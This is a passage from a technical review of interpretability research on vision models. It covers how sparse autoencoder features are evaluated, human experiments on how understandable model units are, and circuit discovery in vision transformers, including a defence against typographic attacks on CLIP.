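| B (striped sparrows) | 1–3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| C (striped woodpeckers) | 4–6, 10 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Matching the attribute to the single unit with the highest F₁ would select A, which isn't about stripes. The greedy procedure starts with B, leaving photographs 4–6 to cover. C has an F₀.₅ of 0.79 for these and A has 0.29, so the procedure adds C. Together, B and C cover all six striped birds and make one mistake, giving an F₁ of 0.92. Adding A would lower this to 0.75, so the procedure stops.

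The overall matching score is the average F₁ over all attributes. A larger dictionary is more likely to match attributes by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when they compare dictionary sizes. Groups of units consistently matched attributes better than single units did.

Some matches failed. Units matched to "orange upperparts" were active on birds with orange underparts, so they represented the colour but not its location. For the rare attribute "purple underparts", none of the four images that most strongly activated the matched units showed it. The second failure fits the artificial test, in which SAEs mostly recovered common features.

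### Changing one attribute at a time

A unit can match a concept well because it responds to something that often appears with that concept. The unit matched to "sports ball" in COCO was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To separate a property from its usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of images that differ in one attribute.

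The synCUB dataset has 2,933 image pairs in which one attribute of a bird changes, for example from a solid to a spotted breast. The synCOCO dataset has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object disappears from a scene. People checked every retained synCOCO pair, but only the synCUB pairs that a classifier had flagged. When annotators checked a sample of the unflagged synCUB pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about a tenth of the bird edits may be faulty.

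The perturbation score, which they call TAPAScore, measures whether the matched units respond to the change:

score = Δ_added − Δ_removed

Δ_added is the change in the share of images that activate the units for the added attribute, and Δ_removed is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose 100 edits turn solid bellies into striped ones. If the units for stripes are active on 10 images before the edit and 60 after, Δ_added is 0.5. If the units for solid bellies are active on 70 images before and 40 after, Δ_removed is −0.3, and the score is 0.8. In synCOCO nothing is added, so the score depends only on Δ_removed.

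The researchers then compared five measures on trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. The matching score dropped clearly without training, and the perturbation score fell to nearly zero. The other three were unreliable:

- The monosemanticity score barely changed.
- A score based on predicting attributes from units failed to separate the conditions on CUB, though it did so on COCO.
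- A measure of how well the SAE preserves each image's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE.

Klotz and colleagues averaged the monosemanticity score over all units, but it was designed for single units and may still rank those sensibly. However, the earlier comparison between SAE units and neurons also relied on averages, so Klotz and colleagues' result makes it more likely that much of the SAE's advantage came from its units being active on few images.

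Increasing dictionary size did not reliably improve the response to the edits. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP features of bird images, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 units, while the perturbation score peaked at a small size and then fell sharply. On COCO, the perturbation score fell in the largest dictionaries for three of the four SAE types. The decline was milder for DINOv2, and Matryoshka SAEs trained on DINOv2 features of bird images did best at the largest sizes.

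Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but the best size probably depends on the amount of data. CUB has only about 6,000 training images, and with one vector per image, a dictionary of 4,096 units can easily overfit. For two SAE types, the reconstruction error on unseen birds rose with dictionary size. The same types matched CLIP's bird attributes best with 512 and 256 units, fewer than the number of embedding dimensions, so these matches do not require superposition.

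Units for attributes that should have stayed the same also switched on or off in 12% of cases on synCOCO and 21% on synCUB. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but 21% is substantial for a test meant to isolate one attribute. Imperfect edits may account for some of the switching.

### Scoring units through captions

Human labels cover only the concepts that somebody thought to label. Language-model researchers have an alternative, the automated interpretability score, in which one model describes a unit and a model then uses the description to predict when the unit is active. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images in five steps:

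1. Train an SAE on patch tokens.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA write a caption for each square.
3. Take the ten images that most activate a unit. Show a language model the captions and activations for five of them, and ask what the active squares have in common.
4. Give a language model this description and the captions for the other five images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the unit's activation in each square.
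5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

They applied this to DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP, using the language model Gemma for steps 3 and 4. The table gives the average score for up to 200 units per SAE. MP stands for matching pursuit, a design that selects atoms one at a time, each based on what is still left to reconstruct.

| SAE | Vision model | Birds (CUB) | ImageNet, 100 classes | Caltech 101 objects |
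|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| ReLU | ViT | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| ReLU | SigLIP | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| TopK | DINOv2 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| TopK | ViT | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TopK | SigLIP | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| MP | DINOv2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| MP | ViT | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| MP | SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

Nearly all of these SAEs reconstructed more than 90% of the variance, so reconstruction is again a poor measure of interpretability. When the researchers shuffled the captions in one configuration, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so Gemma could not predict activations without useful captions.

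The low scores are weaker evidence against SAEs in general, because most of these SAEs were hardly sparse. Each had 12,288 units, and a typical patch activated about half of them in the ReLU SAEs and about 2,450 in the TopK SAEs. The vision models themselves use only 384 or 768 dimensions. Only the MP SAEs, with about 100 active units, come near the sparsity that the linear representation hypothesis requires.

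The ReLU dictionaries also seem to have learned very little. The largest overlap between any two atoms was 0.2111 in all six ReLU dictionaries for the ViT and SigLIP, even though they covered three datasets. Random directions would give about the same overlap, given 12,288 of them in 768 dimensions. Training probably left the atoms almost where they started.

If so, these SAEs are an accidental random-decoder control. For SigLIP, they scored higher than the MP SAEs on two of the three datasets. This suggests that in vision too, an SAE can score fairly high on interpretability without learned atoms, as long as the encoder learns.

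A poor description of a single unit can also score highly. Gemma described one unit trained on bird images as responding to green vegetation, and the description scored 0.76. But among the published examples, a patch of sky had an activation of 6 out of 10, grass had 5 and feathers had 3, so "background" might be a better description.

### Do the standard measures agree?

Chiaburu and colleagues calculated the correlations between seven measures across the 27 combinations in the table. Only three measures had correlations with one another stronger than 0.6: the share of active units, the atoms' distance from real activations, and the largest overlap between atoms. The automated score did not correlate strongly with any other measure. The researchers conclude that no single measure is enough to establish that an SAE is interpretable.

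The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations only weakly support it. The 27 combinations come from only three SAE designs, so the correlations mostly reflect differences between those designs. One of the measures, the share of unit pairs that are ever active together, was almost always 1, so it could hardly correlate with anything.

Their monosemanticity scores are also misleading, because they used the formula as Pach and colleagues printed it, which divides by the number of image pairs. With that formula, the koala unit described earlier would score about 0.00007 instead of 0.8. This may explain why the sparsest SAEs got the lowest scores.

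The researchers also surveyed people to check the automated score. The 16 participants who gave usable answers described two units, one for branches and one for water, and then predicted the units' activations in new images. Across 14 images, Gemma's prediction scores correlated with people's (r = 0.62, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.87).

The interval is wide, and all the images came from two units that were easy to name. The result suggests that similar images are difficult for Gemma and for people. It doesn't show that the automated score ranks units as people would. Testing that would require a survey covering many units.

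Chiaburu and colleagues also compare their scores favourably with a figure of about 0.15 from earlier work on text. But the two numbers do not measure the same thing on a common scale:

- The language model matters. With the same SAE, the vision score ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 depending on which version of Gemma they used, a difference as large as the whole text score. The text study used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.
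- The task differs. A model can predict a water unit fairly well by giving high values to every square of a lake scene, whereas a text unit may be active on one word in a passage.
- The selection of units differs. The vision study chose units with the highest average activation, which favours those that are active over large areas.

The same comparison includes scores of 0.63 and 0.66 for protein models, but these are not evidence that proteins are easier to understand than photographs.

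### Training the same SAE again

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language-model activations and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 units trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared across seeds. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs.

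Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same problem in vision models. They paired the atoms of two dictionaries, D and D′, in the way that gives the highest average similarity:

stability = the maximum, over all pairings π, of (1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ · D′_π(i)

For DINOv2, the stability was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.71 for a ReLU SAE, so the difference between the two types also appears in vision. Fel and colleagues suggest that a value near 0.5 roughly means that half the concepts recur and half are new. However, the average would be the same if every atom had a partial match of about 0.5, so these scores cannot be compared directly with the 30% for Llama.

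Their remedy is to build the atoms out of real activations. They first reduce the activations to 32,000 typical examples, the rows of a matrix C, and then define the dictionary as

D = WC + Λ

Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of WC is a weighted average of the examples. Λ allows small deviations from these averages. On DINOv2, this raised stability to 0.93, while the variance explained was 89%, about the same as for TopK.

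Part of this gain may come from the method itself. In the published pseudocode, each atom starts as one of the typical examples, so runs that share the same examples also start with the same dictionary, whatever the seed. The atoms are also crowded together, which makes them easier to pair. A single direction accounts for about 17% of their total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Recomputing the examples from different images for each run would be a stricter test.

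A dictionary can also be stable without being correct, since one that never changed would be perfectly stable. Stronger support comes from a test on collages of four objects, in which each SAE had as many atoms as there were kinds of object. For DINOv2, the archetypal SAEs identified which objects were present with about 95% accuracy, versus 81% for TopK. However, researchers rarely know the number of concepts in advance.

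Two SAEs can learn different atoms and still describe the same subspace. Suppose a network uses a plane, and one SAE covers it with atoms at 0° and 90° while another uses 45° and 135°. No atom in one SAE has a cosine similarity above cos 45° ≈ 0.71 with any atom in the other, yet both cover the same plane. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Features that varied between seeds had little individual effect on reconstruction or prediction, but they reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across seeds.

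In the SigLIP2 dictionaries, the most heavily weighted directions recurred much more reliably than the rest, which suggests a similar division in vision. A researcher could therefore trust a recurring subspace more than the label on any one of its atoms.

### How much data repeatable features need

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) report in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that more data also makes features more repeatable. They compared SAEs trained on small samples of language-model activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. A feature counted as recovered if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same reference unit with a similarity above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

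| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference although most BatchTopK features were still different, so reconstruction was not enough to detect the difference. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with different seeds might agree even less.

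They also prove that SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same features as the data grow, but only if training finds the best dictionary and that dictionary is unique. The best dictionary is not unique in the plane example, so more data would not help.

The study covers only language models, and its thresholds may not apply to images. But many vision SAEs are trained on far less data than the study's smallest sample. Training on class tokens gives one vector per image, which means about 1.2 million for ImageNet and 50,000 for a medical collection of 50,000 scans. Features from such SAEs need to be checked against a second training run, even if the SAE reconstructs activations well.

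### Comparison with simple probes

Even a unit that reappears when training is repeated may be less useful than a simpler tool. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes using sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did worse than simple linear probes trained directly on a language model's activations. The team also said it was giving SAE research lower priority.

The closest comparison in vision gave a similar result. Klotz and colleagues trained a linear probe for each attribute on the original CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings, and the CLIP SAEs they compared in detail had much lower matching scores than the probes. The probes had an advantage, though, because they learn from labels and can use every number in the embedding, while a matched group has at most three SAE units, each either on or off.

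When Olson and colleagues gave a classifier all the SAE coefficients instead, it was about as accurate on ImageNet as one using the original activations. An SAE can therefore keep the information about a category but spread it across many units, which makes it harder to explain a prediction by naming a few of them.

A linear probe is better for detecting a known attribute. An SAE might be more useful for finding properties that nobody has labelled, but matching its units to existing labels cannot test this. Klotz and colleagues suggest that some unmatched units may represent low-level or background properties that matter to the network. Testing this would require proposing a description of a unit, changing the described property in new images and checking whether the unit responds.

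## Experiments with human viewers

Most of the checks described so far score a unit with labels, edited images or another model. Psychophysics experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled stimuli, can test more directly whether people understand a unit. Researchers show people what activates the unit, then ask them to predict something about it.

A correct prediction is evidence of understanding only if people could not have made it without the explanation. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation accordingly:

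utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Much of the early work on image models measured the first term well and the second badly.

### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced the standard task in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. On one side of the screen, a participant sees nine images that strongly activate a neuron in InceptionV1, and on the other, nine that activate it least. Two new images appear between them, and the participant tries to pick the one that also activates the neuron strongly. A participant who guesses at random will be right 50% of the time.

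People were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs and 82% when they were synthetic images generated to activate the neuron. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people. Without any examples, people performed close to chance.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task to compare models. They had two reasons to expect larger models to be easier to interpret. A larger model has more neurons, so it may not need to store as many features in each. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, so they might rely on features people recognise.

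In one study, viewers gave more than 130,000 responses on 767 neurons in nine models. The models had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. When the examples were photographs, viewers answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model beat InceptionV1, the oldest of the nine, and the newer ViT and ConvNeXt models scored slightly lower.

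The scores also depended on how strongly the new images activated the neuron. Accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues took the images from the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top. So people who could recognise the images that activated a neuron most strongly often could not predict its response to less extreme ones.

### Neurons or dictionary directions

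These experiments tested single neurons, which may be a poor choice if a network stores its features in other directions. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared single neurons with dictionary directions in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, using 481 participants. They found the dictionary directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which rebuilds activations from a dictionary as an SAE does but allows no negative numbers.

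They also noticed that participants could match images by category alone. If the strongly activating images show fish and the weakly activating ones show dogs, a participant can match fish with fish without knowing which part of the fish matters. Where possible, they chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, although they say this only partly solved the problem.

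| Network | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

People understood dictionary directions better than neurons in both networks. The two networks were about equally understandable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet-50 was easier to understand when judged by its dictionary. The 2024 study attributes this pattern to stronger superposition in ResNet-50, because its dictionary directions were spread over more neurons, although a rotation of the features would also spread them.

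### Correct answers from uninformative examples

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with the task. Participants can choose the right image without knowing what the neuron responds to. For example, if the weakly activating examples show corn and so does one of the two new images, they can pick the other one.

To measure the effect, they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each neuron's range, which give almost no information about the neuron. People were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a supervised vision transformer, although accuracy should have dropped to 50%. Borowski and colleagues' condition without examples could not have revealed this, because it also removed the weakly activating images. Three of their participants had said that those images were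 important to their decisions.

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32's is 27 points above its own, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline, because a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points and ViT-B/32 gained 27 of about 46, which is roughly 58% for both. The safer conclusion is that the old task cannot rank models whose scores differ by a few points, because their baselines may differ by more. This weakens the finding that newer models are slightly worse, but it isn't evidence that they are better.

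### Where a unit is active and what it represents

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong image to eliminate. They compared six vision transformers, including two supervised models, ViT-S (small) and ViT-B (base), and base-sized versions of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, they trained a TopK SAE on patch tokens from the final representation. Each SAE had ten times as many units as the representation had dimensions, with 38 units active per token.

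To choose comparable units, the researchers took one image from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and selected the three units that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction for that image. They excluded units active on more than 10% of patches. This gave 545 to 1,305 different units per model.

For each unit, participants saw a synthetic image, nine strongly activating photographs and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the unit's activation changes. In one task, people clicked where they expected the unit to respond in a new image. In the other, they wrote a short description of the unit and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. About 440 people took part, and the analysis kept about 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

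The click score, called localizability, starts from the heatmap of the new image. Let p be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and m the share with a lower value than the heatmap's average. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a unit responds to dogs' ears. The ears are small and very hot on the heatmap, so they raise the average enough that 80% of pixels lie below it (m = 0.8). A click on the edge of an ear, where the pixel is hotter than 95% of the others, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.2 = 0.875. A click on the dog's back, where the pixel is hotter than 60% of the others, scores 0.5 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.375.

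A click on a pixel of average heat scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues call the chance level, but random clicks score 0.75 − 0.5m on average, or 0.35 in this example. The score is therefore biased against units that respond to small areas.

The descriptions were scored for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity, measured with CLIP, between a description and crops of the unit's top images. The score expected by chance is 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same unit.

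### Supervised models scored higher

The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100. The second column scores the same clicks against heatmaps from HSIC, another method based on altering the image. The ImageNet accuracies come from a related abstract by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

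| Model | Localizability (RISE) | Localizability (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
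| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% |

All four foundation models scored below the supervised ViT-B on clicks and on both measures of the descriptions. Instability in the SAEs does not seem to explain the gap. When Colin and colleagues trained a second SAE for each model and kept only the units that appeared in both SAEs, the two supervised models still had the highest localizability.

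The choice of heatmap matters more, because a heatmap is an estimate of which pixels drive a unit. With HSIC heatmaps, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the small supervised model falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The clicks are good evidence that units in DINOv2 and SigLIP are harder to locate than those in ViT-B, but weaker evidence about DINOv3 and CLIP.

Heatmaps of this kind are still better than maps of where a unit is active. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) added patches of an image to a blank canvas, starting with those judged most important to a unit in a CLIP model. Choosing patches by their estimated effect on the unit restored its activation faster than choosing patches where it was most active. This difference may explain why people could locate CLIP's units fairly well, although Kravets and colleagues found that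 patches activating an object's unit in CLIP often lay outside the object.

The click task also lacks the control that exposed the problem with the older task. ImageNet photographs usually have an obvious main object, so someone who ignored the examples and always clicked on that object might do well. If supervised models have more units that respond to the main object, this would raise their scores the most. Asking people to click after seeing uninformative examples would show how much of the gap this explains, but Colin and colleagues do not report such a test.

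The descriptions do not have this problem, and both supervised models stayed ahead when six other image-text models scored plausibility. But these scorers may give higher scores to units that correspond to nameable objects. An accurate description of converging lines may be harder to match to a picture than "stingray", and some of DINOv2's units respond to perspective. Supervised models also learn from category labels, and the study used ImageNet categories to choose both its images and its units. A different set of images could give a smaller gap.

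DINOv2 had the highest confidence ratings, but the lowest localizability and the second-lowest plausibility. Imperfect scoring might explain the low plausibility, but DINOv2 also had the lowest agreement, meaning that people's descriptions of the same unit differed more than for any other model. Different people can find different convincing patterns in the same images, and a researcher who labels DINOv2 units alone would not notice the disagreement.

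The study covers only each model's final representation, so it provides little evidence about units in earlier layers. Zimmermann and colleagues had found that neurons in later layers were easier to interpret than those in earlier layers in both of their CLIP models, but they found no such strong trend in most of the other models. A comparison of whole networks might therefore rank the models differently.

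The participants were lay people, who can reasonably judge photographs of dogs and traffic lights. The experts in Borowski and colleagues' study knew about neural networks, not the subject of the images, so their results don't show that expertise is unnecessary for medical images. A lay viewer may fail to understand a unit that responds to lung nodules because they have never seen a nodule, so clinicians would have to judge such units.

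### Accuracy and locality

Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between localizability and how well a model classifies ImageNet images (−0.48), divides scenes into labelled regions (−0.54) or groups patches that belong to the same object (0.12). They conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent.

Six models are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The 95% interval for the correlation of −0.48 runs from about −0.93 to 0.54, which includes both a strong trade-off and a moderate benefit. The paper calls −0.48 a rank correlation, but it matches the ordinary correlation between the published scores and accuracies. Correlating the ranks gives about −0.75, which is still not statistically significant with six models. The results give no sign that more accurate models are easier to interpret, but they leave open whether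 they are harder.

Locality was a much better predictor. A unit is local if its heatmap is concentrated in a small area. Colin and colleagues measured this with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where x is the list of the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all pixels are equally hot and 1 if only one pixel is hot. For four pixels of which two are equally hot and two are cold, it is about 0.59.

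A model's average locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). This makes sense, since a small highlighted area gives the viewer something definite to look at. Harsher scoring of small areas cannot explain the correlations, because it would weaken them.

But the study used the same RISE heatmaps to measure locality, guide participants and score their clicks. If RISE produces blurrier heatmaps for some models, those models would appear less local and be harder for people to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activation was and how well people understood it, although they compared individual neurons in the older task, not averages for whole models.

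Interpretability was also higher in models that agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. On one dataset, this agreement had a correlation of 0.84 with localizability. Agreement about fine visual detail was not linked to interpretability. Colin and colleagues tested about a dozen properties on only six models, and locality and agreement about broad similarities may be correlated with each other, so neither has been shown to cause interpretability.

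DINOv3 is some evidence that training for locality helps. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability, with slightly lower ImageNet accuracy. But the two models differ in other ways, so a proper test would train otherwise identical models with and without that part of the objective.

### Human judgements of language-model features

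The closest counterpart for text is an experiment by Paulo and Belrose (2025) in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Each time, they looked at five short texts, four that activated an SAE unit and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. Across 56 units they were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was 78% when the activating texts came from the top tenth of the unit's activations.

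Weaker activations were thus harder to understand in both text and images, but in text, accuracy stayed clearly above chance even for the weakest. The two results are not directly comparable because one concerns SAE units and the other neurons. Paulo and Belrose also did the task themselves, on a small language model with 135 million parameters.

Other studies of language models asked people how interpretable a feature seemed. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated SAE features as clearly more interpretable than neurons. On a 100-point scale, randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, while those from two circuits averaged 62.3 and 81.5. Dictionary directions in convolutional networks showed the same advantage over neurons in 2024, so experiments with people give this finding some support in both language and vision models.

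However, ratings measure impressions, which can be wrong, as the DINOv2 result shows. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relied on two of its authors to judge 30 features per SAE and warns that they may have been overconfident.

Most human studies of language-model features are also small. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used 12 raters for 342 features from two models. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), five raters who did not know which SAE a feature came from found three types of SAE about equally interpretable. Automated scoring by language models has become the usual method, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026). Paulo and Belrose found a correlation of 0.85 between one language model's scores on their task and their own, but that does not show whether automated scores would match people's scores on images.

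### Does interpretability improve with scale?

These experiments suggest that larger and better models do not automatically become easier to understand. Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement in interpretability across a 13-fold range of model sizes, and the more recent foundation models scored lower than a supervised model of the same size.

These experiments do not show that size makes models harder to understand. Colin and colleagues chose five of their six models to be about the same size, so their main comparison is between training methods and data. In their only comparison of sizes, the larger supervised model scored 5.7 points higher than the smaller one on localizability and also had higher agreement, while plausibility was almost identical.

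The human studies of language models do not settle the question for text either, because they mostly compare types of SAE, or SAE features with neurons, rather than larger models with smaller ones. A clearer test in vision would compare models of different sizes from one family, such as DINOv3. Meta distilled the smaller DINOv3 models from the largest, so the test would also need small models trained from scratch to separate the effect of size from the effect of distillation.

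## Interventions on circuits in vision transformers

Researchers can predict which images activate a unit without knowing whether the model's answers depend on it. To find out, they have to change the activations and observe the output. They have done this for single units and whole circuits in language models, and several teams have now tried both in vision transformers.

### The standard from language models

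ACDC, a search method from 2023, finds circuits in language models by activation patching. It starts from the full graph of attention heads and MLPs, replaces the activation on one edge at a time with the activation from a corrupted input, and removes the edge if the output barely changes. The remaining edges form the circuit, which researchers then test for faithfulness.

Testing edges one at a time is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge from gradients instead:

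effect ≈ (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output

The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly between an edge's clean and corrupted activations. Suppose the output equals the edge's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 above that, and the activation is 5 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. The gradient at 5 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect, although patching the edge would lower the output from 1 to 0. A variant, EAP-IG, reduces such errors by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs.

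Even in language models, the circuits that researchers find vary with how they define the graph, select edges and measure faithfulness, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

### How Vi-CD searches an image model

Żukowska and colleagues adapted ACDC to images in a method called Vi-CD. The main obstacle was the corrupted input, because the evidence for an object is spread over many patches. Blanking out all of them produces an image unlike anything the model saw in training, and the search might then select edges that respond to the blank area. Vi-CD therefore works as follows:

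1. Take 128 photographs of one ImageNet class that the model classifies correctly. Cut out the object in each and fill the gap with a plausible background.
2. Represent the model as a graph in which all the attention heads of a layer share one input node.
3. Give each edge its corrupted activation in turn and measure the change in the logit, the model's raw score for the class. Remove the edge if the change is below a threshold, and test the next edge on the reduced graph.
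4. Test the final circuit by its classification accuracy, a different measure from the one that guided the search.

The clean and corrupted images have the same background, so an edge that carries only information about the background has nearly the same activation on both, and the search removes it. This keeps the circuit focused on the object, but the circuit also leaves out any shortcut that relies on the background.

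The shared input node keeps the search manageable. A ViT-B has 12 layers of 12 heads, so its graph has about 2,000 edges with shared inputs, compared with about 11,600 if each head had its own incoming edges. But sharing inputs means that all heads in a layer must receive the same mixture of clean and corrupted activations. A circuit can therefore show that attention in layer 9 depends on the output of a head in layer 4, but not which head in layer 9 uses that output, or whether it affects where that head attends or what it copies.

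### Small circuits for object classes

On a supervised ViT-B, Vi-CD's circuits classified images of their class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of the edges, or about 200. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy, and EAP did little better than removing edges at random. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, Vi-CD also found accurate circuits with few edges, while the gradient methods' circuits were inaccurate unless they kept a much larger share of the edges.

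These results show that small sufficient circuits exist in vision transformers, at least for some classes. Żukowska and colleagues say they extracted a circuit for every ImageNet class, but they list thresholds for only 20, nine of which are dog breeds. They also set the thresholds separately for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of the model's performance, so the circuits' small size is more informative than their accuracy.

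Accuracy on one class is also a weak test, because a set of edges that pushed every image towards "zebra" would classify all zebras correctly. Running photographs of horses and cars through the zebra circuit would show whether it is specific to zebras or used for object recognition in general.

There is evidence both that circuits in vision transformers are specific to particular classes and that they are shared across classes. Żukowska and colleagues compared circuits by their Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. The circuit for Pembroke corgis was more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to the one for revolvers, and the revolver circuit was most similar to those for rifles. But when they searched for circuits that tell two classes apart, most of the edges they found belonged to the circuits of both classes. Much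 of each class's circuit may therefore be common to many classes.

Circuits for the same class also differed between runs. When the researchers repeated the search with different photographs, the similarity was typically 0.6–0.8, far above the 0.05 expected for two random circuits that each contain 10% of the edges. Still, a single run is not enough to identify a definitive zebra circuit. The similarity increased as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128.

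Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy. If two heads carry the same information, the search can remove whichever it tests first but must then keep the other. This is plausible, though noise near the threshold would have a similar effect. Edges that start at attention heads were the least stable in both models. Only attention moves information between patches, so the circuits are least reliable in showing how the model combines evidence for an object across patches.

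### Correcting errors caused by written text

CLIP can read, so it may classify a photograph of a dog as an orange if someone has written "orange" on it. To find the circuit behind this error, Żukowska and colleagues used the photograph with text as the clean input and the same photograph without text as the corrupted one. For each component in the circuit, the average difference between the two gave a direction v that represents the text. They then removed this direction from the component's output h:

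h′ = h − α · max(c, 0) · v, where c = (h · v) / ‖v‖²

The number α sets the strength of the intervention. The table shows percentages before and after the intervention, averaged over 13 words that often caused the model to make errors.

| Text layout | Attack succeeds | Accuracy with text | Accuracy without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1 → 2.8 | 34.7 → 50.0 | 57.0 → 55.8 |
| Many small words | 39.4 → 1.6 | 34.7 → 49.1 | 57.1 → 55.7 |
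| Words along the border | 39.5 → 3.1 | 34.4 → 45.0 | 57.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers chose α to reduce successful attacks by about 90%, so the size of that drop is not itself a finding. The important result is that, for two of the layouts, the model lost less than 1.5 points of accuracy on ordinary images and regained most of the accuracy it had lost because of the text. When the researchers intervened on the same number of edges outside the circuit, attacks did not become less successful until the model's general performance had seriously deteriorated. This control makes it likely that the circuit carries the influence of the text.

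A similar control weakens a second result. On a test that adds words such as "rifle" to captions, OpenCLIP matched ordinary images to the altered captions 11.7% of the time. Intervening on circuits for weapons lowered that rate to about 5%, but intervening on random edges lowered it to about 9%. So about two-fifths of the improvement did not require finding the right circuit.

### Circuits made of SAE units

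An edge between two heads shows where information flows, but not what it is about. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* took a different approach in 2025 and built circuits out of SAE units, which people can label. It estimates the importance of a connection from unit u to a unit d in the next layer as

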